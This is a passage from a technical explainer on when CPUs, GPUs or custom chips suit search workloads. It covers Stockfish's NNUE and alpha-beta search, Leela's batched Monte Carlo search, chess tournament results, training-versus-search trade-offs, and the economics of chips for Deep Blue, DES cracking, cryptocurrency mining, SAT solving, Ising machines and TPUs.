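CPU simplex is the better choice when each new subproblem needs only a few pivots, when the tree is small or narrow, or when the bounds have to be very precise to discard subproblems. Many industrial problems have at least one of these features. In such cases a GPU is more likely to help by solving a very large first relaxation, ranking variables for branching or finding a good early solution, while the CPU searches the tree.

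## Why do some game-playing programs run on CPUs and others on GPUs?

The best chess programs come in two designs. Stockfish runs on CPUs and spends about a microsecond on each position. Leela Chess Zero runs a large neural network on GPUs and examines far fewer positions, but evaluates each one much more accurately. Both are open source, and they have played each other in public for years. SAT solving and integer programming have no such regular contest between the best CPU design and the best GPU design.

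### Alpha-beta search

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has three replies to each. A higher score is better for White.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | not needed | not needed |

Black would answer A with the second reply, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B already limits White to 2, so White will prefer A whatever the other two replies are worth, and the program skips them. This method is called alpha-beta search, and Stockfish uses it, as IBM's Deep Blue did earlier. Alpha and beta are the results each side can already guarantee.

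The savings grow quickly with depth. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that if every position has b moves, the search looks d moves ahead, and the program always tries the best move first, then

positions to score = b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

The brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. With 30 moves per position and a depth of eight, the program scores 1.6 million positions instead of 656 billion. A GPU that scored all of them would have to run 400,000 times as fast to finish in the same time.

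However, the program can skip replies to B only after it has finished with A. If two processors start on A and B at the same time, the second doesn't have the 3 yet, so it scores all three replies to B. Stockfish handles this by having every thread search the same position from the top and store its results in one shared table. Small differences in timing send the threads down different branches, and each can reuse what the others have found. This works on hundreds of CPU threads, with diminishing returns. It would work badly on a GPU, because the 32 threads of a warp would keep cutting off their branches at different points.

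### A neural network small enough for a CPU

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with hand-written rules. Stockfish 12 introduced NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish remained a CPU-only program because CPUs can evaluate these networks very efficiently.

The 2020 network's input is a list of about 41,000 yes/no facts, such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f6". At most 30 of them are true in any position. Each fact has a row of 256 whole numbers, and the first layer adds up the rows of the true facts, once from each player's side. An ordinary move makes one fact false and another true, so the program subtracts one row and adds another instead of adding up 30 rows again. A king move changes every fact on that player's side, so the program has to recalculate that side's sum.

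The remaining layers have 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 weights. Each weight is a one-byte whole number, so all of them fit in a CPU core's smallest and fastest cache, and a modern core can multiply 32 or more of them with one instruction. The table of rows takes 21 megabytes, which fits in the shared cache of a large CPU.

Later versions use larger networks on the same principle. Stockfish 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns, and its training now simulates the rounding to whole numbers to reduce the loss of accuracy. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo points respectively. A 46-point lead means an expected score of about 57%.

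### Leela and Monte Carlo tree search

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. In 2017 AlphaZero beat the Stockfish of that time while examining about 80,000 positions per second on four TPUs, compared with Stockfish's 70 million on CPUs. Leela has since replaced AlphaZero's type of network with a transformer, the type behind language models, and Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave report that this improved it substantially.

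For each position, the network estimates the result of the game and gives every legal move a probability of being the best. Monte Carlo tree search uses both numbers to build a tree one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is how many times the search has tried it, N is the total of n over all the moves, and c is a constant. The search repeats this choice at each level until it reaches a new position. It then runs the network on that position and updates the averages along the path. The formula favours moves that have done well, but it also leads the search to try promising moves that it has hardly explored.

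Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* describes BT4, the network that the project sends to competitions. It has 15 blocks, each 1,024 numbers wide, and its file is 365 megabytes. One evaluation takes roughly 10 billion arithmetic operations, about 300,000 times as many as the 2020 version of NNUE needs.

### Filling a batch with virtual loss

Leela evaluates positions in batches because memory bandwidth would limit an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, to about 2,600 positions per second if it evaluated them one at a time.

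But the formula uses the result of each visit to choose the next, so a program that applied it again before the first result came back would follow the same path to the same position. The usual solution is virtual loss, which temporarily counts each unfinished visit as a lost game. In this example c is 1, N is 100, and results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Q | P | n | Value of the formula |
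|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.632 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.597 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.582 |

The first position in the batch comes from A. With one virtual loss, A has 61 visits and an average of 0.541, and its value falls to 0.622. That is still the highest, so A also supplies the second position, and then the third and fourth. After four virtual losses, its value is 0.594, just below B's 0.599, so the fifth position comes from B. The results replace the virtual losses when the GPU returns them.

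The fifth visit went to B although nothing had suggested that A was getting worse. A sequential search might have visited A instead. Larger batches contain more of these second-choice visits, so they use the GPU better but increase the search overhead. Leela uses a milder version that counts unfinished visits but doesn't treat them as losses. Its search can still reach a position already in the batch, and a setting limits how often this may happen before the program sends an incomplete batch to the GPU.

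Leela Chess Zero's recorded tournament settings include a batch size of 896 in mid-2021 and 160 in 2024. The hardware changed in between, but the larger network probably also contributed to the reduction. A transformer of this kind treats each of the 64 squares separately, so 160 positions give the GPU a matrix with 10,240 rows.

### Network time and tree time

Whether a game program should use a GPU depends mainly on how long it spends in the network and how long it spends on everything else, such as generating moves and updating the tree. With all times per position,

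speedup = (tree time + network time on CPU) / (tree time + network time on GPU + launch delay / batch size)

The GPU helps a lot only if the network takes far longer than the tree work and the search can supply a batch.

Stockfish searches more than 500 million positions per second on the highest-end hardware, according to its developers. On a machine with 512 threads, each thread would take about one microsecond per position. A 32-thread laptop searches about 19 million positions per second, or 1.7 microseconds per position for each thread. The forum thread *Leela Hardware Question* reports 8,749 positions per second for Leela with a BT4 network on an RTX 3090, or 114 microseconds per position. A user in *GPU-lco testing* measured 8,900 positions per second on an RTX 4070 Super.

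The next table assumes that Stockfish spends half of its microsecond on the tree and half on the network, that Leela needs 10 microseconds for the tree, and that a CPU core does 100 billion operations per second when running Leela's network.

| Microseconds per position | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Tree work | 0.5 | 10 |
| Network on one CPU core | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| Network on one GPU | At least 5, for the launch delay | 114, in batches |
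| Speedup over one core | 0.2× | About 800× |

Stockfish would run about five times slower with a GPU. Even a GPU that returned every result instantly could only double its speed, by Amdahl's law. Batching could spread the GPU's launch delay over many positions, but alpha-beta would then have to select those positions before it had determined which ones it could skip.

Leela's 800-fold GPU speedup is relative to one CPU core. Relative to all 256 cores of a large server, it would be about threefold, and that server costs much more than one gaming card. The assumptions could be off by several times without changing which hardware is better for either program. The choice between GPU and CPU is less clear for smaller networks, and the Leela Chess Zero project recommends its 512-wide networks for both.

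With enough GPUs, Leela's tree work also becomes a bottleneck. An RTX 5090 is about three times as fast as a 3090 at FP16 arithmetic, so eight of them could evaluate roughly 200,000 positions per second if the speed scaled perfectly. That leaves five microseconds for the tree work on each position, which is too little for one CPU thread under the assumption above. In April 2026, Leela's developers reported many optimisations to both the tree search and the GPU code (*Lc0 Status Update*, reposted by Jung, 2026).

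### Match results in 2025 and 2026

The main contest is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), whose seasons end with a 100-game match between the two best programs. In 2025 Stockfish beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. It won 36 games, lost 21 and drew 43. One of its wins came when Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, which changed the score by only half a point (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025).

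One match of 100 games is weak evidence. The Leela Chess Zero project lists Stockfish's lead in the 2024 match as 49 Elo points, with a margin of error of 49. But Stockfish also beat Leela in the five previous finals, and its total of 335.5 points out of 600 (56%) over the six matches is very unlikely to be luck.

Leela missed the 2026 final. Reckless, which like Stockfish runs on CPUs and uses an NNUE network, took its place and lost to Stockfish 59 to 41 (Chessdom, *stockfish claims its 19th tcec title defeating reckless in the superfinal*). In the league that decided the finalists, Leela scored 50% against Stockfish, though over only a few games (Jouni, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*).

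Chess.com runs a rival event, the Computer Chess Championship. After 52 games of its semifinal in January 2026, Stockfish had 30 points and Leela was last of six with 23, according to Jouni's *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*.

The size of Stockfish's lead depends on the openings. TCEC starts its games from chosen openings, which usually favour one side, and the programs play each opening twice, swapping colours. *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* (2025) describes a fast match played without chosen openings in September 2025, in which 99 of the 100 games were draws. Leela won the other game because Stockfish ran out of time.

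### Is the hardware fair?

The World Computer Chess Championship lets entrants bring any hardware they can get. ICGA's *World Computer Chess Championship* lists one program on a cluster of 3,200 CPU cores and another on 64 cores with four RTX 4090s. TCEC instead provides one machine for CPU programs and one for GPU programs. The table shows the machines it has used since 2025, as described in Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025). The prices come from Jonathan Rosenthal in the forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026).

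| | CPU programs | GPU programs |
|---|---|---|
| Main chips | Two AMD EPYC 9754s, 256 cores in total | Eight NVIDIA RTX 5090s |
| Approximate price of those chips | $5,000 to $10,000, refurbished | $20,000 |
| Power | 720 W | 3,600 W (Chessdom) or 4,600 W (Rosenthal) |

Rosenthal's $5,000 figure for the CPUs could cover one chip or both, which is why there is a range. The higher GPU power figure matches NVIDIA's rating of 575 watts per card. The table omits the GPU machine's two 16-core CPUs.

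Ed Schröder, a veteran chess programmer, asked in the same thread whether 512 CPU threads against eight GPUs was fair to Leela. Another contributor replied that Leela had 174,080 cores. That comparison is no better, since a GPU "core" is only an arithmetic unit. Rosenthal and the programmer Andrew Grant argued that the 2025 match, which Stockfish won, favoured Leela because its hardware cost more and used more power. On their figures, an equal budget would give Leela two to four of its eight cards, and an equal power limit one or two.

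The ratio of CPU to GPU hardware can still decide who wins. In November 2025, Schröder tested the programs at home, with one GPU for Leela and one CPU core for its opponents. *Further testing Leela-0.32* (2025) reports that Leela scored 60.8% against Reckless over 1,005 games. A few months later, a newer version of Reckless with 512 CPU threads finished ahead of Leela with eight GPUs.

Faster hardware for both sides seems to matter less. When TCEC replaced its machines in 2025, Chessdom estimated that CPU performance rose by a factor of 4.5 to 5, while the number of tensor cores rose by a factor of 6.3. Leela's score in the final rose from 41.5 to 42.5. Both programs had also changed since the previous match, so this is only a rough test. Jouni claims in *Lzero is number 5. engine?* that going from 128 to 256 CPU cores adds only 1 or 2 Elo points, but gives no measurements.

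Software also explains part of Leela's decline. Grant points out that Leela has fallen from first place to fifth at Chess.com, which has used the same hardware for years (two AMD CPUs against two A100 GPUs). Leela's developers reported in April 2026 that retraining BT4 had only matched its earlier strength, and a failed storage server had interrupted training. Stockfish improved steadily over the same period. The matches show that a small, fast network can beat a large, slow one on cheaper hardware, but a better large network could still reverse the result.

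### Trading training for search

Game programs use computing power to train a network and then to search during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much computing in one stage can replace computing in the other for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 hours of GPU time, and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training.

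Jones then tested 9×9 snapshots with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. A program that had needed 512 positions per move would then need only the computing power for about 34. Further training can't reduce the search below one position.

Whether the trade saves computing power overall depends on how much the program will play. Ten times the training costs nine times the original training on top, and it saves 14/15 of the search on every move:

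break-even number of moves = 9 × original training / (14/15 × search per move)

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives about 4.1 million operations per tree position for one of Jones's networks, so a 512-position search takes 2.1 billion. If the original training took 10^15 operations, the extra training would save as much computation as it used after about 4.6 million moves. That is far more moves than one player needs, but not many for a program with many users.

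Jones also found that, over the range where strength was still rising, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros later found a similar relationship between training compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* fitted a curve to Jones's results for small searches and accurately predicted the strength of larger ones. These results don't establish that the 15-to-10 exchange rate holds for chess, which is a far larger game than 9×9 Hex.

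Stockfish needs no GPU during a game, but its strength depends partly on work that GPUs did beforehand. Its developers trained the Stockfish 18 network on more than 100 billion positions of Leela evaluation data, and for Stockfish 19 they used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions. Stockfish's small network, which runs on a CPU, thus learns from the evaluations of a large network that needs a GPU.

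### Running whole games on an accelerator

Training by self-play needs millions of games, and they don't depend on each other. A program can therefore fill its batches with positions from different games and avoid virtual loss. Jones ran about 32,000 Hex games at once on a single gaming GPU, with the rules, the tree search and the network all on the card, and trained a network to near-perfect 9×9 play in about three hours.

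Hex suited this because its rules are simple. Jones avoided chess and Go partly because special rules such as castling make fast parallel versions much harder to write. Sotetsu Koyamada and colleagues have since released Pgx (2023), a library with accelerator versions of chess, Go, shogi and other games. They reported that it ran 10 to 100 times faster than existing Python simulators on a machine with A100 GPUs. Python is a slow baseline, so the gain over a well-written CPU program would be smaller.

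DeepMind's mctx library does the same for Monte Carlo tree search. It stores each game's tree in fixed-size arrays and advances all the trees together, sending the network one position from each game at every step. With 1,000 games, the batch always has 1,000 positions, and each tree grows in the same order as in a sequential search. But this batching doesn't speed up the search for a single move. Leela needs that speed in a tournament, so it still has to build its batches from one tree.

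### Chess without search

A strong enough network can choose moves without building a search tree. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.32.0* includes two modes that do this. One plays the move to which the network gives the highest probability, which takes a single evaluation. The other evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best, which takes about 30 evaluations in a typical position, or a few milliseconds on an RTX 3090. Both modes are learning-heavy workloads with hardly any search.

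In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's evaluations, using 10 million games. Without any search, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs its rating was only about 2,300, partly because people often resigned lost positions, while programs played on and the network sometimes failed to finish the game.

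## When does a chip built for one kind of search pay for itself?

A custom chip pays for itself if the search is big enough to justify the cost of designing the chip, and if nobody finds a much better algorithm first. The clearest successes are in code-breaking and Bitcoin mining, which repeat one short, fixed calculation that needs almost no memory. Most classical searches, however, need plenty of memory, and their algorithms keep improving.

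### Design cost and break-even

Before a factory can make the first chip, engineers have to design and test it, and the factory has to make masks, the patterned plates that print circuits onto silicon. These costs are the same for ten chips as for ten million. A custom chip pays if

design cost / number of chips + cost per chip < cost of general-purpose chips for the same work

The research firm SemiAnalysis, which has worked with several chip start-ups, estimates that designing a chip for a 7-nanometre process costs $50 million to $75 million in full, including software. (The nanometre figure refers to a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer.) Suppose a company spends $50 million on the design, each chip costs $1,000 to make, and each does as much searching as a $15,000 server CPU. Each chip saves $14,000, so the project breaks even at about 3,600 chips.

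Suppose someone then finds a better algorithm that runs on the CPU but not on the custom chip. If it is ten times as fast, $1,500 of CPU does the work of one custom chip, the saving falls to $500, and the project needs 100,000 chips to break even. If it is 15 times as fast, the custom chip never pays for itself. Gains of that size do happen in search. On the parking problem in the planning tests, a better heuristic cut the number of states by a factor of about 350,000.

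The same rule can be written in terms of what the buyer would otherwise spend. If custom hardware does the work for 1/s of the cost,

minimum spending on general-purpose chips = design cost / (1 − 1/s)

A chip with a speedup of s = 2 pays for itself only if the buyer would otherwise face a bill of at least twice the design cost. With s = 100, the bill need only be 1.01 times the design cost. Beyond a speedup of about ten, making the chip faster hardly changes whether the project pays, which then depends mainly on the size of the bill.

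*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to Bitcoin mining at 2016 prices. The running costs include electricity and the data centre. One GH/s is a billion hashes, or attempts, per second.

| Hardware | Design cost | Lifetime cost per GH/s | Cheapest choice once the GPU bill would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | none | $2,320 | |
| 250 nm chip | $561,000 | $186 | $610,000 |
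| 180 nm chip | $602,000 | $75 | $867,000 |
| 28 nm chip | $2.8 million | $2.90 | $1.9 billion |
| 16 nm chip | $6.5 million | $1.40 | $5.6 billion |

Even a chip made on a 1990s manufacturing process was 12 times cheaper than a GPU. Khazraee and colleagues argue that accelerator designers often choose too new a process and should give up some surplus speed for a cheaper design, but this works only if the search would otherwise run faster than it needs to.

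Buyers who spend less can use FPGAs, which need no masks. In a textbook example from EDACafe's *Economics of ASICs*, the fixed cost is $21,800 for an FPGA and $146,000 for a custom chip, but each FPGA costs $39 and each custom chip $8. The FPGA is therefore cheaper up to about 4,000 chips. The prices are old, but the trade-off is the same today.

### Deep Blue's chess chips

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 chess chips. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Blue 2 Chess Chip*, each contained 1.5 million transistors, with separate circuits for jobs such as generating moves. Their designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second.

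At that rate, 480 chips could have searched about a billion positions per second, but the machine searched only about 200 million. Ordinary processors searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the chips, so the chips were probably idle much of the time. Alpha-beta search is also hard to divide among many chips, as the previous section explained.

A Stockfish thread on a large modern server searches about a million positions per second, and a single Deep Blue chip searched at least twice as many in 1997. Stockfish would still easily beat Deep Blue, because it evaluates positions far better and skips far more of them. IBM's engineers could adjust the weights in the chip's evaluation, but the features it could detect were fixed in the hardware.

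Hsu calculated that a newer 0.35-micron process would let each chip search 30 million positions per second. On a 0.18-micron process, he thought, a single chip with four chess processors could outpace the entire 1997 Deep Blue machine. IBM didn't build either. Hydra, the best-known later chess machine, used FPGAs and beat the grandmaster Michael Adams in 2005, but programs on ordinary PCs soon overtook it. Chess had plenty of parallel work for custom circuits, but its algorithms kept changing and the market couldn't pay for a new chip each time.

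### The DES key-search machine

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, scrambles data with a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56, or about 72 million billion, possible keys. To show that this was too few, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine to try them all. EFF says the machine took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000.

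According to Rambus's page on the project, the machine had more than 37,000 search units on custom chips. Each unit decrypted a piece of the message with one key, checked whether the result could be readable text, and moved on to the next key. Only the rare keys that passed this check went to a PC for a stricter test, so the units needed almost no communication. Each unit tried about 2.5 million keys per second.

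In July 1998 the machine won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours. Volunteers' PCs, coordinated over the internet by the group distributed.net, had taken 39 days to win the previous one. Clayton gives the figures needed to work out how much of the difference was due to speed and how much to luck.

| | Volunteers' PCs, January 1998 | DES machine, July 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 38.9 days | 56 hours |
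| Average speed (billion keys per second) | 19.0 | 88.8 |
| Share of keys tried before success | 88.4% | 24.8% |

The machine finished about 17 times sooner, but it tested keys only 4.7 times as fast. The remaining factor of 3.6 came from luck in reaching the right key earlier in its search. Trying every key would have taken it 9.4 days.

Most of the budget went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost less than half as much, but EFF didn't need one. Six months later the same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs together broke another DES message in 22 hours, as EFF's *Cracking DES* describes. By 2001 the US government had approved a replacement with keys of at least 128 bits, which no machine can search by brute force.

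### Bitcoin mining, from CPU to custom chip

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. A miner puts a trial number into the block's header, applies the SHA-256 hash function twice, and checks whether the result is below a target. If it isn't, the miner tries another number. SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a better method than guessing.

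Each hash takes 64 rounds per block of data, and each round depends on the one before it, but separate guesses are independent. A custom chip can give each round its own circuit and arrange the circuits in a line. A guess moves forward one circuit per clock tick, and once the line is full, the chip finishes one hash per tick. Many steps within the rounds rotate a number's bits by a fixed distance, which requires an instruction on a CPU but only wiring on a custom chip.

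The table shows each stage of the hardware. The speeds and most of the power figures up to the Antminer S9 come from Taylor (2017), and the GPU's power figure comes from Khazraee and colleagues. The CPU's power is Intel's rating, which an overclocked chip would exceed. The last row is a mining company's figure for its own machine (Bitdeer, 2026).

| Hardware | Hashes per second | Power | Joules per trillion hashes |
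|---|---|---|---|
| Six-core Intel i7-990X CPU | 33 million | 130 W | 3,900,000 |
| AMD 7970 GPU | 680 million | 285 W | 419,000 |
| Board with four FPGAs | 860 million | 39 W | 45,000 |
| 130 nm custom chip, 2013 | 330 million | 2.5 W | 7,600 |
| Antminer S9, 16 nm | 13.5 trillion | 1,323 W | 98 |
| SEALMINER A4, 2026 | | | 9.45 |

ForkLog reports similar figures for rival machines, between 9.5 and 9.8 joules.

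The 2026 machine uses about 44,000 times less energy per hash than the GPU, but only part of that saving comes from specialisation. The GPU was a 28 nm chip, and Khazraee and colleagues' model of a custom chip on the same process needs 454 joules, about 920 times less. The remaining factor of 48 came from newer processes and better designs.

For miners, getting a chip early mattered as much as its efficiency. Bitcoin adjusts the target so that a block takes about ten minutes on average, however much hardware is running, so each miner's share shrank as others added machines. Taylor calculates that difficulty rose by an average of 13.7% every two weeks, so a machine made 57% of its lifetime earnings in its first three months and another 25% in the next three. A buyer whose machine arrived six months late would have lost four-fifths of those earnings. Butterfly Labs, the first company to announce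 such chips, planned to ship in November 2012, but its chips used four to eight times more power than expected, and it took nearly a year to clear the backlog of orders.

A custom chip also has little value outside its task. By late July 2026, Bitcoin's mining difficulty had fallen 19.9% from its peak the previous November as miners shut down machines and moved their power supplies to AI data centres, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). They could reuse the sites and the power connections but not the chips. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reported that in December a day of mining at a million billion hashes per second was bringing in less than $20. At $20, the newest machines cover their electricity only if it costs less than 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. For the older Antminer S9 the limit is 0.85 cents, and almost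 nobody pays that little.

### Functions designed to defeat custom chips

Deep Blue, the DES machine and Bitcoin miners all run a small inner loop on very little data. A chess position, a key and a block header each fit in well under a kilobyte. Designers of other cryptocurrencies wanted to keep mining open to people with ordinary computers, so they chose functions that need a lot of memory. These currencies are a useful test of whether custom chips help when a search needs more memory, because miners have had a strong financial incentive to build them anyway.

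Litecoin, launched in 2011, uses scrypt. Each hash fills a 128-kilobyte table in which every entry depends on the one before. It then reads entries in an order that depends on what it has read so far. A chip that doesn't store the table has to keep recalculating entries.

But 128 kilobytes is small enough to fit on the chip beside the circuits that use it. In Khazraee and colleagues' model, a 28 nm scrypt chip had about 130 times lower lifetime costs than a GPU and used about 170 times less energy per hash. For a Bitcoin chip, the figures were about 800 and 920. The table reduced the advantage of custom chips by a factor of five or six, but GPUs still couldn't compete. A scrypt miner that Bitdeer launched in June 2026 uses 149 joules per billion hashes, about 3,000 times less than the old GPU in that model.

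Ethash, which Ethereum used until 2022, has a table of several gigabytes, too large to fit on an ordinary chip. Every hash reads 64 pieces of 128 bytes each from unpredictable places, 8,192 bytes in all. The roofline rule then gives

hashes per second ≤ memory bandwidth / 8,192 bytes

An RTX 3090's memory bandwidth of 936 GB/s limits it to at most 114 million Ethash hashes per second, which takes 3.1 joules per million hashes at its rated 350 watts. D-Central's *Antminer E9 Pro vs Bitmain ANTMINER XMR Miner X9* lists a custom Ethash machine that does 3,680 million hashes per second at 2,200 watts, or 0.6 joules per million. The custom machine is about five times as efficient, though its advantage is smaller over a GPU tuned to save power. When Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, GPU owners could sell their cards to gamers, but Ethash machines had only a few minor currencies left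 to mine.

In 2018 the manufacturer Bitmain announced the Antminer X3, a mining machine built for the algorithm Monero then used. CriptoNoticias reported that it had ten times the computing power of its competitors. Monero's developers changed the algorithm to shut such machines out, and in 2019 they adopted RandomX. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains that an algorithm has to exploit what a general-purpose CPU does well in order to resist custom chips.

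RandomX uses a 2-gigabyte table and generates new random programs for every hash. As reaster.dev points out, a chip with hard-wired operations is useless when the operations keep changing, so its designer would need to add an instruction decoder, registers and arithmetic units, and would end up designing a CPU. Bitmain more or less did that with its 2023 Antminer X5, a collection of RISC-V processors, which are general-purpose designs with a free instruction set.

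| Machine | Hashes per second | Power | Thousandths of a joule per hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop CPU | 16,000 | 125 W | 7.8 |
| Antminer X5 | 212,000 | 1,350 W | 6.4 |
| Antminer X9 | 1,000,000 | 2,472 W | 2.5 |

The CPU figures come from CoinCalculators' *RandomX Algorithm* and appear to describe a 16-core AMD chip from 2020. The other figures come from D-Central's *Bitmain Antminer X5 vs Bitmain ANTMINER XMR Miner X9*. The X5 was hardly better than the desktop chip, and the X9, announced in January 2026, is about three times better.

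Monero's developers responded in March with a second version of RandomX. According to *RandomX v2 testing*, by the developer SChernykh, each hash takes 53% more operations, and twice as many of them use AES, an encryption method for which modern CPUs have dedicated circuits. The analyst Hugo Quinteiro, quoted by CoinPro.ch, expects Bitmain to adapt and thinks Monero may have to keep changing the algorithm, which imposes costs on everyone who uses it.

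Across the four functions, the energy advantage of custom hardware falls from about 920 times with almost no memory to 170 times with a table that fits on the chip, and then to between three and five times with a table that doesn't. The last two figures are rough because they compare chips from different years, but the pattern makes sense. A custom design avoids the energy used to fetch instructions and predict branches, but it can't read from main memory using much less energy than other chips do.

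SAT solving on large formulas makes scattered reads from a large memory, so it resembles RandomX much more than Bitcoin mining. A custom SAT chip should therefore give a gain of only a few times, unless the whole formula fits on the chip.

### Chips and FPGAs for SAT

Researchers have built SAT hardware since the 1990s. Early designs turned each formula into its own circuit on an FPGA, with separate logic for every clause, so the circuit could check all the clauses against a new assignment at once. But generating the circuit could take longer than solving the formula on a CPU. In 2008 John Davis and colleagues at Microsoft designed an FPGA unit that instead loads the clauses as data within milliseconds. It handles unit propagation and leaves decisions and learning to a CPU. In simulation, propagation ran about 4 to 39 times faster than in leading software. If propagation takes 80% of the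 software's running time, the overall speedup is 2.4 to 4.5 times by Amdahl's law.

More recent designs calculate inside the memory. A grid of memory cells stores the formula, and applying voltages to it evaluates many clauses at once without moving any data. *Accelerating Hybrid XOR-CNF Boolean Satisfiability Problems Natively with In-Memory Computing* (2025) compares several SAT accelerators on ordinary three-literal clauses. The design it proposes is up to 2.4 times slower than two rivals and needs up to 25 times as much energy, though it can also handle parity constraints directly.

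The formulas in that comparison have 20 or 50 variables. A laptop can test all of the million or so assignments of 20 variables in well under a second, and a modern solver needs a few milliseconds at most for 50. By contrast, one of the competition formulas in the TurboSAT tests had 8.5 million clauses. Results on tiny formulas can show which circuit is more efficient, but not that any of these chips would beat Kissat on a problem that someone needs to solve.

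The economics are also discouraging. Suppose a SAT chip costs $50 million to design and does five times as much work per dollar as a CPU. To break even, a buyer would need work that would otherwise cost at least $62.5 million on CPUs. Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in 2022 that the company was running a billion queries a day with SMT solvers, which extend SAT to numbers and other data. If each query took a full second of one core's time, the total work would need about 11,600 cores, or 46 of AMD's Venice CPUs, which list for less than $700,000 in total.

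### Ising machines

An Ising machine is hardware for one type of optimisation problem, named after a physicist's model of magnets. Every variable, or spin, is +1 or −1, and each pair of spins has a weight. The machine looks for the values that give the lowest energy:

energy = Σ w_ij × s_i × s_j

Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, fits this form directly. In a triangle with every weight equal to 1, putting all three points in one group gives an energy of 3 and cuts no links. Moving one point to the other group lowers the energy to −1 and cuts two links, the most possible.

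Many practical problems fit less well. To express a limit such as "use at most seven units of material", the user has to add extra spins and a penalty for breaking the limit. Ising machines are also heuristic, so they can't prove an answer is the best one.

Memory limits how many spins an Ising chip can hold, because a fully connected problem with n spins has about n² weights. STATICA, a research chip cited in *Accelerating Distributed Digital Ising Machines* (2026), holds 512 spins and a quarter of a million weights. A problem with 100,000 spins has up to 10 billion weights, so a designer has to split it across many chips, which must keep exchanging spin values, or store the weights in ordinary memory.

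Partly for this reason, several products sold as Ising machines are programs for GPUs. *Effectiveness of Hybrid Optimization Method for Quantum Annealing Machines* (2025) lists three that handle 100,000 spins or more. New methods are also released as GPU software. *A Continuous Energy Ising Machine Leveraging Difference-of-Convex Programming* (2025), for example, reports lower energies in less time than rival solvers on a single RTX 3090 or V100. Custom Ising hardware therefore has to beat the best GPU program, which improves every year without a chip redesign.

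Many papers rely on weaker comparisons. *A detailed algorithmic study on a reuse-aware, near memory, all-digital Ising machine* (2026) argues for Ising machines on the grounds that they reach more than 99% accuracy while genetic algorithms stay below 95%. Genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate candidate answers, are a weak baseline for these problems. *A comprehensive benchmark of an Ising machine on the Max-Cut problem* (2025) asks researchers to justify their choice of test problems, report how many trials they ran and how far they parallelised each program, and publish their solutions so that others can check them. Its own comparison with two rival solvers uses test problems and results published by the rivals' developers, so it doesn't test all the solvers on equal terms.

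In one of the few independent comparisons, from 2022, Hiroki Oshiyama and Masayuki Ohzeki tested commercial solvers from D-Wave, Toshiba and Fujitsu and a simple annealing program on a PC. D-Wave's solver came first on a collection of practical problems, Fujitsu's on a type of random SAT problem and Toshiba's on a model of disordered magnets. These results don't show that special hardware was the reason, because Toshiba's method runs on GPUs and D-Wave's solver combined its quantum chip with conventional computers.

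### AI chips that aren't GPUs

Google's TPU gets most of its speed from a grid of multipliers called a systolic array. In the first version, in use from 2015, the grid had 256 rows and 256 columns. Each cell holds one weight. Input numbers enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. A cell multiplies the passing number by its weight, adds the sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the new sum down.

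Suppose a 2×2 grid holds the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. If 5 enters the top row and 6 enters the bottom row, the first column produces 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and the second produces 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34. In the full grid, each input is read from memory once and used in 256 multiplications, and no cell has to fetch instructions.

This design wastes most of its operations on a sparse problem. In a formula with 1,000 variables, a clause of three literals fills three of the 2,000 columns in TurboSAT's matrix. A grid that multiplied the whole matrix would do useful work in 0.15% of its operations. TPUs suit game programs better when those programs spend most of their time running a neural network, and they can also run the tree search itself with a library such as DeepMind's mctx.

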